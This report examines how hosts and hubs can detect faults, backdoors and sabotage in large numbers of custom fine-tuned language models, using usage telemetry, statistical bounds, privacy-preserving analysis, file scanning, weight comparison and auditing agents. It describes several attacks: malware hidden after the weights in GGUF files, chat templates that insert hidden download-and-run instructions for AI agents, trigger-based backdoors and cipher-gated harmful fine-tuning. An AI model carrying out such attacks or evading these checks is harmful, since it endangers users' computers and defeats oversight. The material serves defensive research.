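Concern about shared faults is older than language models. In 2003, *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, by the security researcher Dan Geer and six co-authors, argued that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft software, so one attack could disable a large share of them at once. The computers were a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop.

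Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each of n models has a probability p of failing in a given week. The expected share that fail is p, whether or not the models are related, so variety doesn't reduce the average number of failures. It reduces the variance, and with it the chance of a very bad week. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two models, then

variance of the share that fail = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

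When ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as n grows. When ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below 0.1 × p(1 − p), the variance for ten independent models. By this measure, a million models with a correlation of 0.1 offer no more protection than ten independent ones.

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, and the evidence is against it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. A shared base architecture and a shared developer each raised the rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points. Some of the agreement probably occurs because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others.

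More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy, and finds that question difficulty explains little of it. As custom models improve, their failures may become less independent.

Models from different developers probably share faults partly because they are trained on much of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this as a partial explanation for its finding that errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those correlations are higher than shared faults alone would produce, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

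Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. The models may have been right to reject some of those applicants, but using different models didn't make the employers' decisions independent.

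Critics of the monoculture argument in computing have mostly attacked its practical conclusion. They argue that a single platform is easier to defend because experts can concentrate on it and one patch can fix every machine. This benefit extends to hosted models, where one company can correct or withdraw a base model for all its customers, but much less to downloaded models, whose owners may never hear about the fix. Theorists have also questioned premise 4 in the case of hiring. Peng and Garg, cited by Kim and colleagues, argue that applicants can benefit on average when all employers use the same model, because the applicants it favours get more offers to choose from.

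Variety among models protects against some faults. If one letting agency makes a mistake in its training examples, another agency with its own examples won't have the same mistake. Variety protects much less against a jailbreak that works on the base model they share, or a bug in the runtime they both use.

### Faults that only one user sees

Faults also take longer to discover in models with few users. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, and one affected user in 20 reports it. A popular model with a million conversations a day would give 100 bad answers a day, and users would report five of them. A custom model with 12 users who each have ten conversations a day would give a bad answer about every 83 days, and its users would report one about every four and a half years.

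Some faults also depend on how a person writes. Betley and colleagues trained a model to be misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. Attempts to remove misalignment can accidentally have a similar effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites experiments in which Dubiński and colleagues tested three methods for preventing misalignment in commercial models. The methods reduced misalignment, but the remaining misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, including some harmless prompts. A person who writes such prompts might see the fault every day, while colleagues who use the same model never do.

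The owner of a small custom model may not be looking for faults. Qi and colleagues give the example of a customer who fine-tunes a well-tested model into a tutor for high school students and trusts the original safety tests, without realising that the fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards. The customer could have another AI model check the tutor's answers, but that model might miss the same faults. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake themselves. The bias was often larger when the judge and the model it judged came from the same company.

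A widespread fault can look like a series of isolated cases. If a million custom models, each with 12 users, inherited the fault described above from the same base model, they would produce 12,000 bad answers a day and lead to 600 reports, but nearly every report would go to a different operator.

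## Detecting misbehaviour from usage data

The 600 daily reports from a million small models would be easier to connect if all the models ran on the same host. The host could see that the reports described the same kind of bad answer and that the models shared a base. It could also search its logs for bad answers that nobody had reported. These logs are a form of telemetry, which is data about a running model's use and behaviour, sent to someone who can analyse it. Hosts have a lot of telemetry overall, but often too little about any one custom model to draw firm conclusions about it.

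### What a host can record

The host of a model can record the time, model, prompt and reply for each request. In OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning, a custom model's identifier contains the name and date of its base model, the customer's organisation and a unique code. The identifier of a copy saved partway through training also gives the number of training steps. Someone searching the logs can therefore find every conversation with one version of a model, or with all the models built on a particular base.

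The host can also log tool calls, which are the model's requests to other software, such as to search a database or send an email. The customer's own software often carries out these requests, so the host may have a record of a request to send an email but not of the result. Other useful records are user complaints and flags from classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as violent or harmless.

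Companies that use models from several hosts need logs in a common format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes one. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* recommends logging a fine-tuned model under a more specific name than its base model. Otherwise, all of a company's custom models could appear under one name. The format also covers models on the company's own machines. It may change, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* was still labelled "Development" in April 2026.

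Hosts don't keep all the data they could. For example, when Microsoft tests a customer's fine-tuned model for harmful responses, it logs only whether the model is fit to deploy. After an incident, an investigator can't tell from that record whether the model passed easily or barely.

### How flags become an alert

Microsoft says it monitors Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, with classifiers that check each prompt and reply for harmful content and rate its severity. Other software then scores the customer's pattern of use, giving more weight to frequent or severe flags and to signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged conversations, and Microsoft employees may read them if the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem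 before losing access.

Microsoft runs this analysis separately for each customer resource, roughly one customer's installation of the service. A separate feature ranks individual users if the customer sends an identifier for each one. OpenAI recommends that customers attach a scrambled identifier for each end user so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. These systems are designed mainly to find people who misuse a model. The host would have to group the same flags by model and version to find a faulty model.

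Even then, the letting agency's false answer about repairs probably wouldn't raise a flag, because it is polite and contains nothing a harm classifier is meant to detect. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 53 per cent of verifiable public AI incidents as silent. Ordinary software monitoring measures error rates, response times and availability, which show whether a system responds but not whether the response is right. The paper recommends also tracking the length of outputs, their similarity to earlier ones, and task-specific measures of quality. For example, the agency could count how often replies about repairs tell the tenant to pay. A jump from 2 to 30 per cent would be worth investigating even if nobody had complained.

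Someone also has to read a sample of the conversations, because automatic measures only find the problems their designers thought of. *MATRI* (2026) describes a weekly review of conversations with a multilingual maternal health assistant. Reviewers removed duplicates and greetings, then looked for missed emergencies, unnecessary escalations, calculation errors and replies that ignored earlier messages. They used the review to find new kinds of failure, not to estimate an overall failure rate. That rate is hard to estimate for a model with few users, even with perfect records.

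### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 conversations with a custom model and finds no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce it 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

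If a reviewer reads 200 conversations and finds no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than about 1.5 per cent of the time (3/n, where n is the number of conversations). They can't rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent, which would be unacceptable for a model that gives advice about medicines.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A model with 200 conversations a month would take twelve and a half years to reach that number. A host with 150 equally busy sibling models could collect as many in one month.

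The 3/n rule is valid only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If the host relies on complaints, and only one affected user in 20 complains, the upper bound on the failure rate is 20 times higher. A month of 200 conversations without a complaint would then be compatible with a failure rate of almost 30 per cent. The rule also requires the conversations to be independent and typical of future use. Ten nearly identical questions from one tenant provide little more evidence than one, and conversations from the summer may include few questions about broken boilers.

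### Pooling evidence from sibling models

Combining conversations from 150 sibling models, all fine-tuned from the same base model, is valid if they have about the same failure rate. Similar rates are plausible for a fault inherited from the base model, provided that the siblings use the same version of the base and similar settings, and that their users ask similar questions. They are much less plausible for a fault introduced by fine-tuning. Even harmless training data weakened refusals in some experiments but not in others, so one model's good record may be weak evidence about its siblings.

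*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) notes that pooling scarce conversations by subject relies on a similar assumption. If an analyst groups all questions about repairs, a good answer about a dripping tap counts as evidence that the model would also answer well about a collapsed ceiling.

Pooling can hide a fault in one sibling because it measures only the average. Suppose one of the 150 models fails in 1 per cent of conversations and the other 149 never fail. The average rate is 1 in 15,000, so the family meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 even though one member's failure rate is 100 times that limit. The faulty model would fail twice on average in its 200 conversations a month. There is a 13 per cent chance that it wouldn't fail at all in a given month, and the pooled data would then contain no sign of the fault.

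Treating each model separately avoids this problem but gives weak bounds. If each model has had 200 clean conversations, the 1.5 per cent bound holds for any one model chosen in advance. To be 95 per cent confident that all 150 bounds hold at once, the host can allow each one only a 1-in-3,000 chance of being wrong, which raises each bound to about 4 per cent.

A hierarchical statistical model is a compromise between the two. It assumes that each custom model has its own failure rate, but that the rates in a family tend to cluster around an average. In a simple version, the estimate for one model is

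estimated rate = (s × m + k) / (s + n)

where m is the family's average failure rate, k is the number of failures in this model's n conversations, and s is the number of conversations that the family average counts for. Suppose the average is 0.1 per cent and s is 1,000. For a model with two failures in 200 conversations, the estimate is (1 + 2) / 1,200, or 0.25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent from its own data alone. With 20 failures in 2,000 conversations, the estimate rises to 0.7 per cent, because the model's own record now outweighs the family's.

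The analyst can estimate s from the data. If the siblings' failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, s should be small. With an s of 100, two failures in 200 would already give an estimate of 0.7 per cent. More complex versions add levels for models that share training data or a chat template.

However, this method works badly for a model that is very different from the rest of its family. If someone has sabotaged one model among thousands, the formula pulls that model's estimate towards the average of models it no longer resembles. The host should also set an alarm on each model's own count of failures, and accept that some alarms will be false.

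### False alarms across a million models

When few models are faulty, most alarms can be false even if the test is accurate. Suppose a host runs one million custom models and 100 of them are faulty. Its test catches 90 per cent of the faulty models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. That produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At half an hour per alarm, checking them all would take about 5,000 hours.

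Those figures may be optimistic. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) evaluates an AI agent that looks for deliberate attempts to make a model harmful through fine-tuning. The agent could inspect the training data and the model before and after training, far more than a usage log provides. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 56.2 per cent of the attacks. On the same million models, these rates would produce 56 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. The evaluation also included only five harmless fine-tuned models, too few to represent the variety a large host would see.

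A second test on the flagged models helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. In the table, each further test is assumed to be as accurate as the first, and the host runs it only on models that failed the previous one.

| Tests failed | Faulty models | Sound models | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

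The second test has to cover only 10,089 models, so the host can use a slower method, such as sending each model a long series of test questions. But every test misses some faulty models, and after three tests 27 out of 100 have been missed.

Different classifiers' errors are often related. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A custom model made for players of the game might trigger such a classifier every day. A second classifier trained on similar examples could easily make the same mistake, whereas a person would recognise it at once.

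Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. For each model, the host calculates a p-value, the probability that a sound model would look at least as bad as it does by chance. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the host then ranks the models from the smallest p-value to the largest. With a million models and a target rate of 10 per cent, it finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k / 1,000,000, and flags the first k models. If it flags 100 models, each has a p-value of 1 in 100,000 or less, and about ten of them should be sound.

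The stricter threshold makes faults in small models harder to find. Suppose a sound model gives a bad answer in one conversation in 1,000. In a sample of 200 conversations, three bad answers would flag a model at the 1 per cent threshold, but the 1-in-100,000 threshold would require five. A model with ten times the normal failure rate would reach three bad answers about a third of the time, but five only about 5 per cent of the time.

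The host can recover some of this lost sensitivity by checking whether the weaker alarms cluster within a family. If all 1,250 siblings in a family are sound, a 1 per cent false alarm rate should produce 12 or 13 alarms. If there are 60, the likely explanations are a fault in something the siblings share or a harmless shared quirk that triggers the test. Checking a few of the 60 by hand would usually show which.

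### Models that keep learning

Evidence about a model applies to the version that produced it, and custom models may soon change often. Thinking Machines Lab already publishes a recipe for continual learning, in which a model trains on new material without starting again. If a model with 200 conversations a month updates every night, each version has only about seven. Even if none of those seven shows a failure, the version's failure rate could still be as high as 35 per cent.

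Older conversations still provide some evidence about the current model if each update is small. One approach is to weight each day's evidence at 90 per cent of the next day's. The total then levels off at the equivalent of 70 conversations, so the bound never falls below about 4 per cent, however long the model runs. The 90 per cent figure is only a guess about how quickly the model changes, and a single night of bad training data could make it badly wrong.

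The host can also look directly for changes in the answers. *A Distributional Framework* proposes recording a model's normal distribution of responses and measuring how far later ones move from it. One measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Suppose 90 per cent of the letting agency's replies about repairs used to tell tenants that the landlord pays, 8 per cent referred them to the contract, and 2 per cent told them to pay. If the shares are now 80, 8 and 12 per cent, the distance is (10 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 10 percentage points. But if only 20 tenants ask about repairs in a month, that shift is only two replies, which could easily be chance.

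### What practitioners told NIST

All these calculations assume that somebody has the records and is responsible for looking at them. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is often not the case. The study, which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops in April and May 2025. It lists 216 attendees (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at a larger meeting of NIST's AI Consortium), but elsewhere gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from 87 papers into themes.

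Participants reported that logging is difficult when the parts of a system run in different places. In the letting agency's case, the host might have the model's replies, the company that built the website might have the chat sessions, and the agency might have the complaints. Without a shared conversation number, nobody could easily match these records.

Information also fails to reach the people who could use it. A base developer may not know how people are using its model unless the company that deployed it monitors usage and shares what it finds. Logs can contain personal data that the company can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Participants also noted that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and weren't sure where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

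Several participants asked who should do the monitoring, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Custom models make both questions harder. The host of a model that answers questions about tenancy law has the logs but may not know which answers are correct, and the agency that knows the law may never look at the logs.

The study is good evidence that experienced people encounter these problems, but it doesn't measure how common they are. The reviewers worked from notes of the workshops instead of recordings, and the literature search ended in June 2025.

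### The privacy objection

Monitoring custom models can reveal private information about the people who use them. The logs of a law firm's model may contain clients' secrets, and those of a personal model may contain its owner's medical questions and private messages. Removing names protects users less than it would with a popular model, because if a model has only 12 users, anyone who knows what it is for may be able to guess who asked a particular question.

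AI companies can analyse conversations in bulk without having people read them. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. As Tamkin and colleagues explain, one AI model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details. The system converts the summaries to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar summaries into clusters, and discards any cluster with too few conversations or user accounts. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

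In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing every conversation from a million models, each with 12 users who have ten conversations a day, would cost about $59,000 a day, or 6 cents per model.

The privacy rules that make Clio acceptable also make it poorly suited to finding a fault in a model with few users. If a cluster must include many accounts, the results will omit a problem that affects only 12 people. Clio's definition of private information covers small organisations, such as a 15-person business, as well as individuals. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio can't identify rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Their published results leave out business customers.

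When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. A host looking for faulty custom models would probably need to do the same. Users' privacy would then depend mostly on who has access and what the rules allow them to do.

Even the normal version of Clio may leak private information. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) attacked a local copy containing synthetic medical conversations and extracted the target's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases. Testers in an outside audit commissioned by Anthropic couldn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider attackers who add their own conversations to the data. They argue that a mathematical guarantee needs to replace Clio's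 protections, which rely on AI models following instructions to remove private details.

Differential privacy is one such guarantee. The host adds random noise to each count it releases, so that including or removing one person hardly changes the probability of any result. At a common setting (ε = 1, with each person counted at most once), the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If 300 people out of 1,800 had a problem, the released count would still be close to 300, but if three out of 12 had it, the count might well come out as one or five. The counts are therefore useful for detecting faults shared by a large family of models, but much less useful for faults confined to one model with few users.

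Another option is to run the detector on the user's device and send back only a warning or a count. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested a language model that runs on consumers' devices with no server-side moderation. It invented answers to 69 per cent of questions that contained a false premise. No signal that took little computation to get from a single answer identified these failures reliably, but checking whether the model's answers were consistent cut confident inventions from 75 to 3 per cent. This check takes extra computation but doesn't need access to the model's weights. It would probably miss the letting agency's fault, though, because a model that has learned a false rule from its training examples will repeat it consistently.

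A third response is to keep the text of conversations only briefly. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Azure OpenAI stores prompts and replies for at most 30 days to detect abuse. Microsoft also lets approved customers with sensitive data turn off this storage and human review, though it warns that detection may then be less accurate. A host can delete the text but keep counts of conversations and failures for each version, which are all the 3/n rule requires. But if a tenant complains after six weeks, the host can no longer find the other tenants who received the same false answer.

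### What remains for downloaded models

Whoever runs a downloaded model can keep a full log, but unless they share it, it won't help anyone find the same fault elsewhere. One participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

Publishers and runtime developers can ask users to share data voluntarily, much as antivirus programs report the files they find. If 5 per cent of users agreed, collecting the 30,000 conversations needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 600,000 conversations in total. The volunteers might also differ from other users. People who download a model to keep medical questions private are unlikely to share them, so the data would underrepresent faults in medical answers. It would also miss fraud, because people who download a model to commit it won't report it.

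Written complaints have similar problems. Workshop participants warned that users mostly ignore pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users answer them. This matters more for estimating how often a fault occurs than for discovering it, since a single good complaint may be enough to reveal it.

The other source of evidence is the people and systems that the model affects. If a model sends emails, buys things or breaks into computers, the recipients, shops and victims may have records even if its operator has none. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude, so Anthropic could see how they used the model. Microsoft separately published a report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, investigators would have had only the evidence from the people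 and systems affected.

A model that only gives advice leaves fewer traces than one that also takes actions. If the models used by several letting agencies told tenants the same false thing about repairs, some of those tenants might go to a housing charity, and an adviser there might be the first person to notice a pattern. But the adviser would see only the agencies' names and couldn't tell from them that the models came from the same file.

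## Detecting misbehaviour by scanning files, weights and behaviour

An inspector can find some faults before anyone uses a model. They can search its files for things that don't belong, compare its weights with those of its base model, or ask it questions and judge the answers. These checks don't need logs or complaints, so they work for downloaded models as well as hosted ones. A hub can inspect everything it publishes, and the letting agency could have inspected its model before installing it.

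### Reading the files

Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face for hidden malware and published the scan through a security project called Malspark. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of these repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. The scan, on 26 November 2026, found five malicious models from two accounts. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day.

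A scanner can check GGUF files without reading all 2.56 petabytes. Each file starts with its settings, including the chat template, and a table of where each block of weights is stored. Software can read the template and calculate from the table where the file should end. If the file is longer than that, someone has added data to it. Düzgün's scanner, gguf-radar, can make a first check without downloading the whole model, according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (自由時報, 2026). The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026).

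An account called Mir2k had hidden a Windows program after the weights in two of the models. Runtimes read only the parts of the file that the table lists, so both models loaded and chatted normally. The program could steal passwords and give an attacker remote control of the computer, but it couldn't start by itself. Mir2k later changed the chat templates to make the models begin every reply with a command that would start the program if a user copied and ran it.

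The other account, timdedid, used only templates. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a hidden instruction to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that can run commands on the user's computer. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

Mir2k uploaded its models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November, the day of the scan (KIberblick, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). An inspector who read only the templates on 25 November would have passed both models. Checking file lengths would have exposed them but missed timdedid's models, which had nothing hidden after the weights. A clean result therefore applies only to the version scanned and the checks the scanner made. A hub has to scan again whenever an uploader changes a file, and a user who has checked a model should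 record its hash and treat any update as a new model.

Existing defences didn't help. Antivirus programs raised no alert on the live files. KIberblick notes that Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, whereas a model with nine billion weights, like one of Mir2k's, takes about 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. timdedid's models were much smaller, but they contained extra text in the template rather than a virus.

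By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but downloads had reached 2,807. The next day, KIberblick found a copy of one of timdedid's models on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. The copy had a different name, but its SHA-256 hash matched the malicious file's. People who had already downloaded any of the models also still had them. Nobody knows how many computers were infected. Düzgün's headline mentions more than 2,400 victims, but the download count doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, and loading the model wasn't enough to start Mir2k's program.

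The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, but it could find only what it was designed to look for. Researchers showed in 2021 that malware can also be hidden in the least significant bits of the weights without changing the file's length. Other attacks don't use GGUF files. Two days before the scan, the security company JFrog reported a fake Llama model on Hugging Face that contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The program ran when a user loaded the model and allowed the model's code to run. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, but it had given no warning about one later version, which contained no weights (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

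A hub can't ban all models that run code, because many legitimate ones use designs that standard software doesn't support. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. They first identified which scripts could run during loading, because counting weaknesses in unused scripts would have exaggerated the danger. They then ran three general code checkers, which flag a lot of code that is careless but not malicious. They also applied a set of rules that recognise known malicious patterns but miss attacks nobody has described yet.

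Stricter file formats can remove some hiding places. The loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects any file that the declared weights don't fill exactly, so it would block Mir2k's method of hiding a program but not a poisoned template.

File scanning is much better at finding attacks on a user's computer than at finding bad answers. If the letting agency's template falsely said that tenants must pay for repairs, a scanner looking for hidden commands would not flag it. If the model had instead learned this rule in training, the files would look normal.

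### Comparing the weights with the base model's

Nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from billions of weights, but the changes that fine-tuning made are easier to study. For each matrix, the inspector subtracts the base model's weights from the custom model's:

ΔW = W(custom) − W(base)

With a separate adapter there is no need to subtract, because ΔW is simply BA. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the change into a sum of simpler ones, in order of strength:

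ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern, v, in the matrix's input and adds another pattern, u, to its output with strength σ. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 such terms per matrix, so an inspector can look at all of them.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these patterns to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. They took the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices in every layer, then recorded how closely the model's internal activity matched each pattern during ordinary conversations. They flagged any later prompt that produced a match outside the normal range. Across nine combinations of training method and trigger, this caught 93 to 100 per cent of the prompts containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. The inspector doesn't need to know the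 trigger in advance, because the trigger activates a pattern that ordinary prompts don't.

The monitor gives false alarms while it is still learning the normal range. After n ordinary prompts, the latest one has a 1/n chance of having set a new maximum for a given pattern and a 1/n chance of having set a new minimum. With t patterns, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 40 = 1,280 patterns, so the rate is sure to be below 1 per cent only after 256,000 prompts. A custom model with 200 conversations a month would take many years to reach that number, but its operator can use public collections of conversations instead, as Zhong and Raghunathan did.

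This method has two drawbacks. It works while the model is running, so it protects only people whose host or runtime uses it. It also needs the right base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan analysed the custom weights without subtracting a base, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model. Ogawa and colleagues give this as one reason to verify a model's ancestry instead of trusting the base named on its hub page.

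An inspector can also compare the internal activity of a custom model with that of its base model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of unrelated text through both models. They subtracted one model's activity from the other's at the first five tokens and averaged the results. They then found the words closest to this average difference. They also amplified the difference and added it to the custom model's activity while the model wrote.

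The results often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the team amplified the difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training data containing only number sequences, and "cat" and "kitty" were among its closest words. In tests on 33 models, an AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

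However, these traces may be unusually clear in models built for research. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models had overfitted to training data on a single topic, and mixing in unrelated data mostly removed the traces. A customiser might mix in such data innocently, to preserve a model's other skills, and an attacker could do it to avoid detection. Even a clear trace might show only that the letting agency's model had learned about repairs, which the agency already knows, and someone would still have to notice that the rule it had learned was false.

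Whether a change is a fault also depends on what the customer wanted. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gave an AI reviewer a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose and a one-page summary of the words that the weight changes affected most. The backdoored models wrote code that sent data to the wrong web address whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said that the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models.

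The reviewer was much worse at finding changes that the summary wasn't designed to show. It flagged 6 of the 15 models that sent an extra request to another address, and none of the 12 that altered a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored adapters, which changed only the parts of the network that relate words to one another. Half of the summary covered a different part.

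Detectors designed for adapters have done better. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the strength and spread of its changes, then trained a simple classifier on labelled examples. The classifier correctly sorted every test adapter in three model families. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), even basic measures of the size of BA separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. Such checks take little enough compute to run on a million adapters, because they read only 34 megabytes per adapter and never run the model.

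Perfect scores in these experiments don't guarantee good results on a real hub. A classifier trained on known backdoors may miss an attack that leaves different traces. Bulut also points out that the clean models in such tests had learned ordinary tasks. As far as Bulut knows, none had a harmless hidden rule as narrow as a backdoor, or a similar change a customer had requested. The detectors may therefore be responding to unusually narrow training, which is often legitimate.

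Bulut got better results by running the models. The script gave the base and custom models the same six ordinary coding tasks and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, the reviewer caught 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and 46 of the 47 other backdoored models, and wrongly flagged one of 48 clean adapters. The script compares probabilities instead of finished answers, so it can reveal a suspicious word that the model has become more likely to write but normally still wouldn't. A host can easily make this comparison, but many commercial services give customers only the finished text.

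### Questioning the model

Customers who fine-tune a model on a host's servers have to upload their training data, which gives the host another source of evidence. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that gives each custom model a risk score from 0 to 10. The earlier false-alarm calculation used this agent's results. The agent can read the training data, query the original and fine-tuned models, and send a standard set of 330 harmful requests, which it can rewrite to suit the suspected attack.

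That last ability matters because many malicious models refuse ordinary harmful requests. In one of the eight attacks, the model gave harmful answers only when the user wrote in a cipher. The agent worked out the cipher from a few training examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a harmful question. The original model couldn't decode the question, but the fine-tuned model answered it.

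The team audited each of eight malicious and five harmless models 20 times. The table gives the share of audits of malicious models that detected the attack, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and adapted harmful requests | 47.7% |
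| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% |
| Ten audits using training data and questions, plus a final audit | 50.7% |

An agent that could only query the models did barely better than chance. Someone who downloads a custom model is usually in the same position, since the publisher may not release the training data.

The false alarm rate is uncertain because only 100 audits were of harmless models, so 1 per cent is a single audit. Some of the high scores for harmless models were also reasonable. A model trained on Kashmiri text, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. A persistent auditor can get a harmful answer out of almost any model, so one bad reply doesn't prove that someone sabotaged the model.

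An audit that used only training data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1. Auditing a million models this way would cost about $1 million. If 100 of them were malicious, the agent would find about 20, at $50,000 each, and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Running ten audits of each model and a final one to review them would find about 51, but would cost more than $10 million. Egler and colleagues say only that the version with all tools costs more than the simple one.

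The dollar it takes to audit one version of a model adds little to the $120 that the team spent on an average fine-tuning job, but it could exceed the cost of training a small adapter. Auditing a million personal models after every nightly update would cost about $365 million a year. A host could reduce this by auditing only models whose weights had changed a lot, or whose files or adapters had failed a cheaper check.

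Like a harm classifier, the agent would probably miss the letting agency's fault. To catch it, the auditor would need a list of questions about tenancy law with correct answers. A housing charity could write the list once, and a hub could use it to test every model that claims to advise tenants.

### Secret triggers and models that recognise tests

Ordinary questions are unlikely to set off a backdoor if only the attacker knows its trigger. The Gemma model that Bulut tested has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which can form about 69 billion pairs. If the trigger is one particular pair, a tester who tries a million random pairs has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of finding it, and the chance is even smaller for a longer trigger.

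Testers who have the training data may find a backdoor's trigger in it, as Egler and colleagues' agent did. A prompt may set off a backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. The behavioural test in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* relies on this, but the tester still has to choose words close enough to the unknown trigger.

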